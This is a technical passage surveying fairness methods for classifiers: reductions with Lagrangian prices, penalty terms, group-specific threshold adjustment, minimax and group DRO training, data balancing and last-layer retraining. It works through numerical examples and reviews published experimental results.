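- group 2's rate − overall rate ≤ 0.05
- overall rate − group 2's rate ≤ 0.05

Equalized odds has the same form, but with separate averages for each group's positives and negatives.

The next step gives every constraint k a price λₖ, which is zero or more, and adds the constraints to the error rate. The result is called the Lagrangian:

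L = error rate + Σₖ λₖ × (amount by which constraint k exceeds its limit)

Agarwal and colleagues treat the search for a classifier as a game. One player sets the prices to make L as large as possible, with a cap B on their total. The other chooses the classifier to make L as small as possible. Each round has three steps:

1. The first player raises the prices of constraints that the last classifier broke, relative to the others.
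2. The algorithm converts the prices into a cost for labelling each training record positive and a cost for labelling it negative.
3. The second player trains a new classifier to minimize the total cost.

The game ends when neither player can gain more than a small amount ν by changing strategy. The final predictor is an average of the classifiers from all rounds. Step 3 is ordinary training on weighted records, so the method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights.

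### One round with numbers

In the two-group example, each group has 1,000 people with scores of 0.9, 0.4 or 0.1. Suppose the classifier sees only the score and the price cap B is 10. The prices follow the rule

λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ))

where every θ starts at 0 and changes after each round by a step size, here 2, times the amount over the limit. All four prices therefore start at 2 and cancel out, so the first classifier is the ordinary one, which labels people at 0.9 positive. It selects 40% of group 1, 10% of group 2 and 25% overall.

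| Constraint prevents | Amount over the limit | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's rate being too high | 0.10 | 2.55 |
| Group 1's rate being too low | −0.20 | 1.40 |
| Group 2's rate being too high | −0.20 | 1.40 |
| Group 2's rate being too low | 0.10 | 2.55 |

For demographic parity, the prices add this amount to the cost of a positive label for a member of group a:

λₐ / pₐ − Σ_b λ_b

Here pₐ is the group's share of the records, and λₐ is the penalty for its rate being too high minus the penalty for its rate being too low. λₐ is 1.15 for group 1 and −1.15 for group 2, so assigning a positive label adds 2.30 to the loss in group 1 and subtracts 2.30 in group 2. A wrong label still adds 1.

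| Record | Cost of a positive label | Cost of a negative label | Treatment in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, truly positive | 2.30 | 1 | Negative, weight 1.30 |
| Group 1, truly negative | 3.30 | 0 | Negative, weight 3.30 |
| Group 2, truly positive | −2.30 | 1 | Positive, weight 3.30 |
| Group 2, truly negative | −1.30 | 0 | Positive, weight 1.30 |

Each person's weight is the difference between the penalties for labelling them positive and negative. With these penalties, retraining treats everyone in group 1 as negative and everyone in group 2 as positive. But the classifier can't see the group, so it has to give the same label to everyone with the same score. Of the 500 people with a score of 0.9, 400 belong to group 1, and the average penalty across all 500 is 0.58 higher for a positive label than for a negative one. At scores of 0.4 and 0.1, the average penalty is also higher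 for a positive label, by 0.20 and 0.17. The second classifier therefore labels nobody positive.

### Why the result is random

The second classifier has no gap, so the penalties fall in later rounds until it is worthwhile again to label people with a score of 0.9 as positive. This happens at an extra penalty of 1.33 for group 1, where the two classifiers do equally well. If the steps are small enough, the average settles on using the first classifier a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time. The gap is then a third of 30 points, which is exactly the limit, and accuracy is 71%. This is the same score-only rule found directly in the discussion of group thresholds.

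The randomised rule is more accurate on average than any deterministic rule that meets the limit. The best deterministic rule labels nobody positive and has an accuracy of 64%. However, the randomised rule can give different decisions to two people with identical records.

For developers who need a deterministic classifier, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search. It trains one classifier for each of many combinations of penalties for fairness violations, then picks the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With two groups, the search has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which they consider too computationally demanding.

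The finished classifiers don't need the sensitive attribute A, because group membership affects only the costs in training. However, Agarwal and colleagues included A among the inputs in their experiments to allow a fair comparison with thresholds, so their results don't measure how well the method works without it.

### Why calibration does not fit

The method requires the set of people each average covers to be fixed in advance. Demographic parity averages over everyone in a group, and equal opportunity over the group members whose true label is positive, so the classifier doesn't affect either set. Predictive parity averages over people the classifier labels positive, and calibration over people it gives a particular score, so both sets depend on the classifier.

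This also means that averaging classifiers does not average the share of their positive labels that are correct. In group 2, that share is 90% at a threshold of 0.5 (90 of 100) and 57% at a threshold of 0.3 (170 of 300), for an average of 73%. But using each threshold half the time gives, on average, 130 correct positive labels out of 200, or 65%. Selection rates and true positive rates do equal the average of the rates at the two thresholds.

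### Guarantees and results

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the lowest possible error within the limits, but the guarantee depends heavily on the cap B. Even without sampling error, a constraint may exceed its limit by up to (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, that is about 10 percentage points, as much as the whole gap allowed in the example. Raising B to 100 reduces the excess to about one point but multiplies the worst-case bound on the number of rounds by 100. For demographic parity with two groups, that bound is already about 26 million when B = 10.

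Sampling error adds to this. For most kinds of model, it shrinks with the square root of the number of records used to compute each average, so halving it takes four times as many records. For equalized odds, the relevant number is the count of records in the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as the positives in a minority group.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat group thresholds and two ways of altering the training data. Almost every method removed most of the gap with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data on occupations.

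### More than two outcomes

The original method handles only yes-or-no labels. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to several classes, such as low, middle and high admission scores. Its version of demographic parity requires the model to predict each class at the same rate for every group, so nobody has to decide which class is favorable. Equalized odds applies the same requirement separately to the records in each true class. With two groups and five classes, there are 20 constraints for demographic parity and 100 for equalized odds. In each round, the method gives every record one weight per class, then retrains the model as if the record belonged to the class with the highest weight.

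The researchers compared the method with plain logistic regression on seven datasets. It reduced every measure of unfairness on all seven, and in 90% of comparisons at least one version of it beat logistic regression on both fairness and F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here counts all classes equally. Predictions got worse mainly on the two datasets with the most classes. One of the fairness measures is weak because it adds the differences in true and false positive rates before taking the absolute value, so a 10-point gap in true positive rates can cancel an opposite 10-point gap in false positive rates.

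The extension can also enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together, within a tolerance. On the Adult income data, constraining only selection rates made the gaps in error rates worse. The combined constraint reduced all the gaps on all three datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, though usually by less than a constraint aimed at one criterion did.

### A penalty on the gap

A simpler approach is to add the gap to the loss. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual form for demographic parity:

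(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × |selection rate of group a − selection rate of group b|

The developer picks a penalty weight λ between 0 and 1, trains once and checks the gap in error rates between groups. The penalty is zero if the model labels everyone positive or everyone negative, so a large λ can produce a useless model. The reductions method instead starts from a limit on the gap and finds the penalty weights that meet it.

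In the two-group example, if the classifier uses only the score, the best rule labels people with a score of 0.9 positive when λ is below 0.4 and labels nobody positive when it is above 0.4. The gap jumps from 30 points to zero as λ passes 0.4, so no value of λ gives a gap of 10 points. Real scores take many values, so the jumps are usually smaller.

A penalty also tends to move the smaller group's rate towards the larger group's. Each person has equal weight in the average loss, but each group has equal weight in the gap, so closing the gap by changing decisions in the smaller group adds less to the loss. Suppose group 1 in the example has 9,000 people and group 2 has 1,000, with the same scores as before and a separate threshold for each group. The most accurate way to reach demographic parity leaves group 1's selection rate at 40% and raises group 2's from 10% to 40%. If the sizes are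 reversed, it leaves group 2's rate at 10% and cuts group 1's from 40% to 10%. In this example, whether group 2 gains or group 1 loses depends only on which group is larger. A developer who wants to help a particular group should therefore check both selection rates, not just the difference between them.

### Why the gap needs a smooth substitute

Each training step depends on how small changes in the parameters affect the objective. A tiny change in a score doesn't change the predicted label unless the score is right at the threshold, so selection rates usually stay the same. Developers therefore replace the predicted labels in the penalty with something that changes gradually, often the model's raw output.

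A substitute for selection rates, such as average scores, can be equal across groups when the selection rates are not. Suppose half of group 1 scores 0.8 and the other half 0.1, while everyone in group 2 scores 0.45. Both averages are 0.45, so a penalty on the difference between them is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the model selects half of group 1 and nobody in group 2. The training-only method that favored long-haired job candidates in Lipton and colleagues' simulation used a substitute of this kind.

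Song and colleagues asked when minimizing a smooth objective leads to the decisions that minimize the original one. Their main example is logistic regression with a penalty on raw outputs. For a person with outcome y (1 or −1) and raw output t, the objective is

log(1 + exp(−y t)) + λ (A − π) t

where A is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, π is group 1's share of the population, and the model labels the person positive if t is above zero. Averaged over everyone, the second term is proportional to the difference between the groups' average outputs. The output that minimizes the objective corresponds to a score of

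S = P(Y = 1 | X) − λ (P(A = 1 | X) − π)

Labelling people positive when S exceeds 0.5 is the best rule without A, as given in the first section. The substitute therefore does no harm here, even though average outputs differ from selection rates.

The general theorem for demographic parity concerns the slopes of the loss and the penalty at t = 0, where the label changes. Under some technical assumptions, the smooth objective gives the right decisions if and only if three conditions hold:

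- The slope of the loss is lower for true positives than for true negatives.
- The difference between those slopes equals the difference between the two groups' slopes in the fairness term.
- The slopes of the loss and the fairness term cancel for a person exactly at the intended threshold.

The second condition puts both terms on the same scale. If only the scale is wrong, the effect is the same as using a different λ, so tuning λ on held-out data will largely correct for it.

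In the logistic example, the guarantee fails if λ is too large, because S has to lie between 0 and 1 for everyone. Suppose the groups are equally large and someone has a 2% chance of being positive and a 90% chance of belonging to group 1. For λ above 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, S is negative, and the objective keeps falling as the person's output goes towards minus infinity. A λ of 0.05 moves each person's threshold by at most 2.5 percentage points, so when some predictions are very confident, the range of λ covered by the guarantee may be too narrow to close a serious gap. Exponential loss avoids this limit because it grows fast enough to outweigh the penalty at any λ.

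The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function of the features. Song and colleagues bound the error when training stops short of the minimum. In the logistic example, if the smooth objective is some distance above its minimum, the original objective is within the square root of half that distance of its best value. Stopping 0.02 above the minimum therefore guarantees only that the decisions are within 0.10 of the best.

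They then tested the approach on 150,000 credit records, predicting serious default. The groups were borrowers under 25 and everyone else, and the model used age only during training. Without a penalty, the true positive rates differed by 12.7 points. At λ = 0.9 the difference was 0.15 points, with practically no change in the cost of errors, but at λ = 2 it was 48.9 points. In this formulation, the penalty rewards higher outputs for one group even after the groups are equal.

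The gap's fall from 12.7 points to a small number is convincing, but the near-zero value reported at λ = 0.9 is imprecise. Only about 217 defaulters were under 25, so one person changes the group's true positive rate by almost half a point, and chance alone gives that rate a standard error of about three points. The researchers also chose λ using the same predictions on which they reported the gap.

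### Thresholds from the curves of attainable error rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed adjusting thresholds after training instead. The method needs only each person's score, group and true outcome, so a hospital could apply it to a purchased model without access to the model's features or training data.

The method starts with a curve for each group, known as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The two-group example has these points:

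| Label positive | Group 1: false positive rate | True positive rate | Group 2: false positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scores of 0.9 | 7.7% | 75% | 1.3% | 37.5% |
| Scores of 0.4 and above | 30.8% | 91.7% | 17.1% | 70.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Any point on the straight line between two neighboring points is also attainable, by choosing at random between their thresholds. So is any point between these lines and the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and the labels carry no information. Each group therefore has a region of attainable error rates.

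For equal opportunity, the developer chooses a point at the same height in each region. For equalized odds, both groups need the same point, so it must lie where the regions overlap. The point with the fewest errors is always at a corner of the overlap, so it is easy to find. In the example, the curves cross at a false positive rate of 4.5% and a true positive rate of 44.3%, where the model would make 459 errors. The corner at 17.1% and 70.8% gives the 429-error repair from the previous section.

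Exact equality is often unnecessary, and a small tolerance can prevent many errors. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) let each group have its own false positive and true positive rates, as long as neither rate differs between groups by more than a chosen amount r. Finding the best rates is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. With r = 5 percentage points, the best solution in the example leaves group 2's rates unchanged and moves group 1 to a false positive rate of 12.1% and a true positive rate of 75.8%. The total falls from 429 errors to 379, which removes almost half of the errors that exact equality added to the unconstrained total of 320.

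### Meeting several criteria approximately

Jiang and Dobriban use the same regions to meet several criteria at once. Limits on selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are all linear in a group's position on the graph. Predictive parity isn't, because the share of correct positive labels (PPV) is a ratio, as it was in the reductions method. Their solution is to fix a target q for the PPV. The requirement that a group's PPV be at most q + δ/2, for example, becomes

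p TPR ≤ (q + δ/2) (p TPR + (1 − p) FPR)

where p is the group's base rate and δ the largest gap allowed. This is linear, so a computer can solve the problem for each value of q on a grid and keep the best solution. The last step produces the chosen error rates by randomizing, for example by replacing some of a group's labels with coin flips.

Jiang and Dobriban allowed gaps of up to 5 points and averaged results over 50 random splits of two datasets, COMPAS and ACSIncome. ACSIncome is used to predict income from US census surveys and has five groups here. The table also includes a rival method that constrains only selection rates.

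| Dataset and constraints | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| COMPAS, selection rates | 67% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| COMPAS, all four | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| ACSIncome, none | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| ACSIncome, selection rates | 78% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 35 |
| ACSIncome, all four | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

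Constraining selection rates lowers accuracy by one point but widens the gap in positive predictive value (PPV) between groups. Constraining all four measures lowers accuracy by 7 points on COMPAS and 10 on ACSIncome. Little of this loss is due to the algorithm, because even an ideal adjustment of the same scores, chosen with the test outcomes known, reached an accuracy of only 62% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome. The average gap in PPV is still 7 points, which is slightly over the limit, but Jiang and Dobriban count this as a success because the excess is within the variation between runs.

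They also report that their method changed only 6% of labels on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. These figures can't include every change from the unconstrained model, because a 10-point fall in accuracy requires at least 10% of the labels to change. The 3% counts only the changes made by the final randomizing step, after the method has moved the thresholds.

Adding a criterion for negative labels made the problem much harder. On ACSIncome, the researchers required the true positive rate, PPV and the share of negative labels that were wrong to be within 10 points of each other across groups. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and although the model met all three criteria, the gap in false positive rates grew from 9 points to 57.

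### Comparing the two routes

Cruz and Hardt argue that many papers made thresholds look worse than they are, for two reasons. Researchers often required thresholds to achieve exactly equal error rates while allowing their own method a small gap. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could perform better simply because its model produced better scores.

To correct for the second problem, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". They take a model trained under a fairness constraint and choose the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy. This shows how good its scores are without the constraint, so they can compare models on equal terms and then apply fair thresholds to the best one.

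Cruz and Hardt ran 11 tests on six datasets, mostly US census surveys with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. For each test, they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. The fairness methods included two versions of the reductions method. The main tests used the four largest racial groups and measured the gap in true positive rates or false positive rates, whichever was larger. Cruz and Hardt chose the model whose unprocessed predictions were most accurate on validation data, then set its thresholds for each tolerated gap, in steps of one percentage point.

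On new data, this single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The next best were the main version of the reductions method and a fairness-constrained form of gradient boosting. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the same model without constraints, while setting thresholds added little time.

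Ordinary training didn't always give the best scores. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method, in one case from the reductions method's grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped these methods. The study supports searching widely for the most accurate scores, whatever training produced them, and then adjusting the thresholds.

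Cruz and Hardt's finding also seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that thresholds sometimes made more errors than their method at a similar level of fairness. But Agarwal and colleagues used much smaller datasets and tested thresholds only at exact equality. Cruz and Hardt's comparison is more informative for large tables of data, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when a group has only a few hundred members.

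### When training-time constraints are still needed

The case for equalising error rates during training is clearest when the developer can't use a person's group at prediction time, either for legal reasons or because the group is unknown. Cruz and Hardt's comparison doesn't apply here because its thresholds depend on race.

Adjusting thresholds after training can also work poorly when the model is too simple to produce good scores for every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that this adjustment is nearly optimal if the scores are close to the best possible, and Woodworth and colleagues later constructed examples where it is not for less flexible models. Suppose a scoring rule may use only one feature, half of each group is positive, and group 1 has 90% of the people. Feature X₁ gives the right answer for 95% of group 1 but only 50% of group 2. Feature X₂ is right for 80% of the positives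 and 80% of the negatives in both groups. Ordinary training picks X₁, which is right for 90.5% of people overall.

Adjusting this model's thresholds after training can equalise error rates only by reducing accuracy to 50%. X₁ contains no information about outcomes in group 2, so that group's true and false positive rates are equal at any threshold. Equalized odds then requires group 1's true and false positive rates to equal each other too. Applying the constraint during training would instead produce a model that uses X₂ and is 80% accurate. A model that could use both features and the group wouldn't have this problem.

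Training-time constraints may also be the better choice for outcomes with more than two classes. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their method with an existing way of adjusting a finished model's predictions, and the adjustment gave a worse balance of fairness and accuracy than the unmodified model. They tested only one such adjustment, on logistic regression, so better ones may exist.

The case for thresholds is less certain for images and text, because Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. Large neural networks may produce scores far from the best possible, which weakens the case, but constraints in training also have problems. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Between training data and new data, the violation of equalized odds increased more than ten times as much as the error rate did.

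This is probably because a large network can classify every training image correctly. Every group then has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, so the constraint is met and no longer affects training. Error rates differ between groups only on new images.

Deng and colleagues' remedy is a larger safety margin for rarer cases. During training, their method subtracts this margin from the network's output for the correct class, so the network must favor that class more strongly to achieve the same loss. The basic margin grows as the class gets rarer. A class with a sixteenth as many examples gets twice the margin, if the other settings are equal. The smaller group within each class can get an additional margin, which the developer tunes. Combined with an existing fairness method, these margins reduced fairness violations on new data in several datasets. The developer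 still has to measure each group's error rates on data the network has not seen, because rates that are perfectly equal on the training data can differ on new data.

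## Training for the group with the worst performance

A developer can train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, instead of requiring equal results across groups. Among the models available, this never gives any group a higher error rate than it would have if error rates were equalized. The best-known algorithm for this approach, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), raised accuracy for the worst-served group in a set of face photographs from 25% to 88%. In later experiments, training on equal numbers of records from each group produced similar results. The approach works poorly when one group's outcomes are much harder to predict than the others', because that group can dominate the training.

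### Minimizing the largest group loss

The quantity to minimize, called the minimax objective, is the largest of the groups' average losses:

min over θ of maxₐ Lₐ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Unlike in pooled training, the sizes of the groups don't matter. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a further reason to use this objective, in a setting where the groups are patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. Doctors may order other tests in future, which would change the mix of groups. Whatever the new mix, the average loss can't exceed the largest group loss, as long as the patients within each group stay the same.

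Minimax training can select a model with unequal error rates. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20% in two groups, and another has 22% in both. Minimax training selects the first because its highest group error rate is lower. A developer who insists on equal error rates has to choose the second, although the first has a lower error rate in both groups.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, no group has a higher error rate under the minimax model than under a model with equal error rates across groups. Let e be the equal-error model's error rate in every group. The minimax model is the candidate with the lowest maximum group error rate, and the equal-error model is one of the candidates, so the minimax model's error rate is at most e for every group.

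On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex at the same time, the minimax model had group error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%. Training for equal error rates gave every group a rate of 38% to 39%. These are results on the training data, and both models received race and sex as inputs.

A developer who must have equal error rates can still start from the minimax model and then make it worse for the better-served groups until the rates match. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that this is at least as good for every group as training the same kind of model to have equal error rates.

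Training for equality can give a well-served group's records a negative weight, which rewards the model for errors on that group. Minimax training never uses negative weights, so it works with standard methods such as least-squares regression.

Some measures are unsuitable for minimax training because a useless model can score perfectly on them. For example, a model that labels nobody positive has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues' second algorithm instead minimizes the overall error while keeping each group's rate below a ceiling γ. On COMPAS, the model with the fewest errors had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Lowering that rate to 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and lowering it to zero gave 44%.

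### How group DRO works

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version of group DRO that can train large neural networks. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, then pick one of its training records.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size and the loss is the model's loss on that record.
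3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the record, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

For a simple example, suppose all the weights change at once and two groups have average losses of 0.2 and 0.8, weights of 0.5 each and a step size of 1. The weights become 0.5 × exp(0.2) = 0.61 and 0.5 × exp(0.8) = 1.11. Dividing by their sum gives 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 95% of the weight after five updates. In practice, the second group's growing weight makes the model improve on that group and often get worse on the first. Training settles when the two losses are equal or when the model can't improve further on the second group.

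The weights are noisier when each step uses only one record. If the record comes from the first group, that group's weight rises to 0.55, even though the model already performs better on it. Over many steps, the second group gains weight because its losses are larger. Sagawa and colleagues found these gradual changes more stable than an earlier method that trained only on the worst group at each step. Group DRO took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

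Training can take much longer when there are many groups, as when a developer combines sex, race and age band. For convex losses (those with no misleading local minimum), Sagawa and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) give an algorithm whose required steps grow roughly linearly with the number of groups. It picks each group with probability proportional to the group's weight instead of picking all groups equally often. Going from 4 groups to 16 then multiplies the required steps by about 4 instead of 16. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on their guarantee by more than a constant factor.

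### Why a perfect fit gains nothing

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on recognizing blond hair in CelebA, the set of face photographs. They defined four groups by combining sex with hair color. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by treating "male" as a sign of dark hair. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

| Training | Average: pooled | Average: group DRO | Worst group: pooled | Worst group: group DRO |
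|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference to the worst group's performance, because a large network can fit the training data almost perfectly. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the average loss and the largest loss are both almost as low as they can be, and changing the groups' weights has almost no effect. Deng and colleagues met the same obstacle with equalized odds on the same photographs.

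A strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, prevents the network from memorizing all the training examples. It then makes more errors on those examples, and the training objective determines which groups have the most errors. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the training photographs was only 40.4% for pooled training, compared with 93.4% for group DRO.

Two methods that fit the training data almost perfectly can still produce different models. In a second experiment, the researchers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. With standard settings, group DRO correctly classified 76.9% of new pictures in the worst group, compared with 60.0% for pooled training. The paper's text nevertheless describes the two methods as performing similarly.

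Small groups tend to have the largest difference between training accuracy and accuracy on new data. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a term to each group's loss:

Lₐ + C/√nₐ

Here nₐ is the number of records in group a and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The best value of C for the bird photographs was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 photographs) and 0.03 to the loss of the largest (3,498). With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C overcorrected, so the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

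### Groups that combine attribute and outcome

Sagawa and colleagues define groups by combining an attribute with the true outcome, and how the groups are defined can matter more than the algorithm. In the two-group example from the first section, both groups have an error rate of 16%, the lowest that the scores allow. If the sensitive attribute A alone defines the groups, minimizing the largest error rate does not change the model, even though it misses far more of the positives in group 2.

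Separating positives from negatives gives four groups.

| Error rate | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, truly positive | 25% | 8.3% |
| Group 1, truly negative | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| Group 2, truly positive | 62.5% | 29.2% |
| Group 2, truly negative | 1.3% | 17.1% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for everyone halves the largest error rate but adds 80 errors in total. The objective now limits the same four rates as equalized odds but doesn't require any of them to be equal.

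Martinez and colleagues also included the outcome when they predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, using eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 19.0% with pooled training to 72.6% with minimax training, while average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. Much of this gain probably comes from grouping by outcome rather than by age or ethnicity, because the researchers included the outcome after finding that the pooled model did badly on patients who died.

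Minimax training hardly changed accuracy in the Adult income data when groups were defined by sex alone. With logistic regression, it raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%, changes about as large as the variation between runs. The model is less accurate for men because a smaller share of women in the data have high incomes, which makes women's incomes easier to predict. Minimax training would therefore focus on men, even if the developer's concern was that the model overlooks high-earning women.

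### When one group is harder to predict

Group weights can improve a model only to a limited extent. Martinez and colleagues derive the best score for any set of weights μₐ, assuming squared loss, unlimited data and a fully flexible model that doesn't receive A:

S(x) = Σₐ μₐ P(x | a) P(Y = 1 | x, a) / Σₐ μₐ P(x | a)

The score for a person with features x is an average of the scores that would be best for each group. A group counts for more if it has a larger weight or if those features are more common in it.

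Each group's loss then has two parts. One is the loss that would remain even if the model were trained only for that group, because the features don't fully determine the outcome. The other is the average squared distance between S and the group's own best score. The weights affect only this distance. If the features predict outcomes in the same way in every group, or reveal which group a person belongs to, the distance is zero and reweighting has no effect.

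The unavoidable part of a group's error can make minimax training give poor results. Suppose everyone has the same features, group 1 makes up a tenth of the population, and 50% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are truly positive.

| Training | Weight of group 1 | Score | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 10% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
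| Minimax | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Group 1's loss can't fall below 0.25, because its outcomes are as unpredictable as coin flips. Minimax training reaches that minimum by giving group 1 all the weight. Compared with equal weights, this lowers group 1's loss by 0.04 and raises group 2's by 0.12. Martinez and colleagues require that a model do "no unnecessary harm", meaning that no other model is better for one group and at least as good for the rest. The minimax score meets this condition because it slightly lowers group 1's loss.

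Wrongly recorded outcomes have the same effect as unpredictable ones. Martinez and colleagues therefore limit their method to data with trustworthy outcomes.

Developers have several ways to stop a hard group from dominating. One is Diana and colleagues' ceiling on group loss. With the ceiling set at 0.29, the best score in the example is 0.30, the same as with equal weights. Another is to subtract each group's unavoidable loss and minimize the largest remainder, which also gives 0.30. Estimating the unavoidable loss requires training a separate model for each group, so the estimate is unreliable for small groups.

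Soma and colleagues suggest capping each group's weight when a few unusual groups would otherwise dominate the objective. With ten groups and a cap of one third, the objective becomes the average loss of the three worst groups. They also describe a more general version that ranks the groups by loss and gives each rank a fixed weight.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses a penalty that pulls the group weights towards equal values. One group in its CT scan data, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training scans. Without the penalty, a large step size on a small dataset could move nearly all the weight to a single hard group. If the penalty has strength τ, the best weights are proportional to exp(loss/τ). In the example with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, a τ of 1 keeps the weights at 0.35 and 0.65, however long training lasts. With a τ of 0.1, the second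 group would get more than 99% of the weight.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also includes a parameter that controls how far the weights may move from equality. Developers can choose the strength of any such limit by checking the largest group loss on validation data, which are records kept out of training for comparing models.

### Balancing the data instead

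A much simpler remedy is to train on equal numbers of records from each group. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two ways of doing this. One discards records until every group is as small as the smallest, and the other keeps all the records but samples each group equally often. The table shows each method's accuracy on new data from the worst-performing group.

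| Method | Faces | Birds | Sentence pairs | Online comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Discarding records | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Discarding records from the face dataset leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 photographs, about 3%. A model trained on these is nearly as accurate for the worst group as one trained with group DRO. Across the four datasets, each pass through the data took an average of 5 minutes instead of 39.

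Group DRO is clearly better only on the sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" are a misleading clue in that dataset. Sagawa and colleagues had found the same exception. In their experiment, equal sampling reached 64.8% in the worst group, below both pooled training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%), because the model fitted the rarest group but did worse on the others. They also prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same model as group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist, and where they do, finding them is as hard as running group DRO.

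Pooled training also does much better in this table than in the original experiments. Its worst-group accuracy on faces is 79.7%, compared with 25.0% to 41.1% in Sagawa and colleagues' main results and 47.8% in their wider search. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. More thorough tuning therefore seems to achieve part of the improvement once credited to group DRO.

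Choosing the right model on validation data may matter more than the training method. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for discarding records and by 14.9 points for group DRO. They conclude that group labels are more valuable for choosing a model than for training it.

### Retraining only the last layer

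Another method needs group labels for only a small part of the data. The last layer of a neural network computes its answer as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have learned. A developer can train the whole network in the ordinary way, then replace the last layer with a new one trained on held-out records with equal numbers from each group. The method relies on the earlier layers having learned the useful features as well as the misleading ones.

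Retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out records are unbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the improvement came mainly from held-out records that were better balanced across groups than the training data. When the balance was the same, retraining the last layer was no better than pooled training. They had first suspected that the network maps all training records of one class to nearly the same features, so that fresh records give the last layer better information, but their measurements didn't support this.

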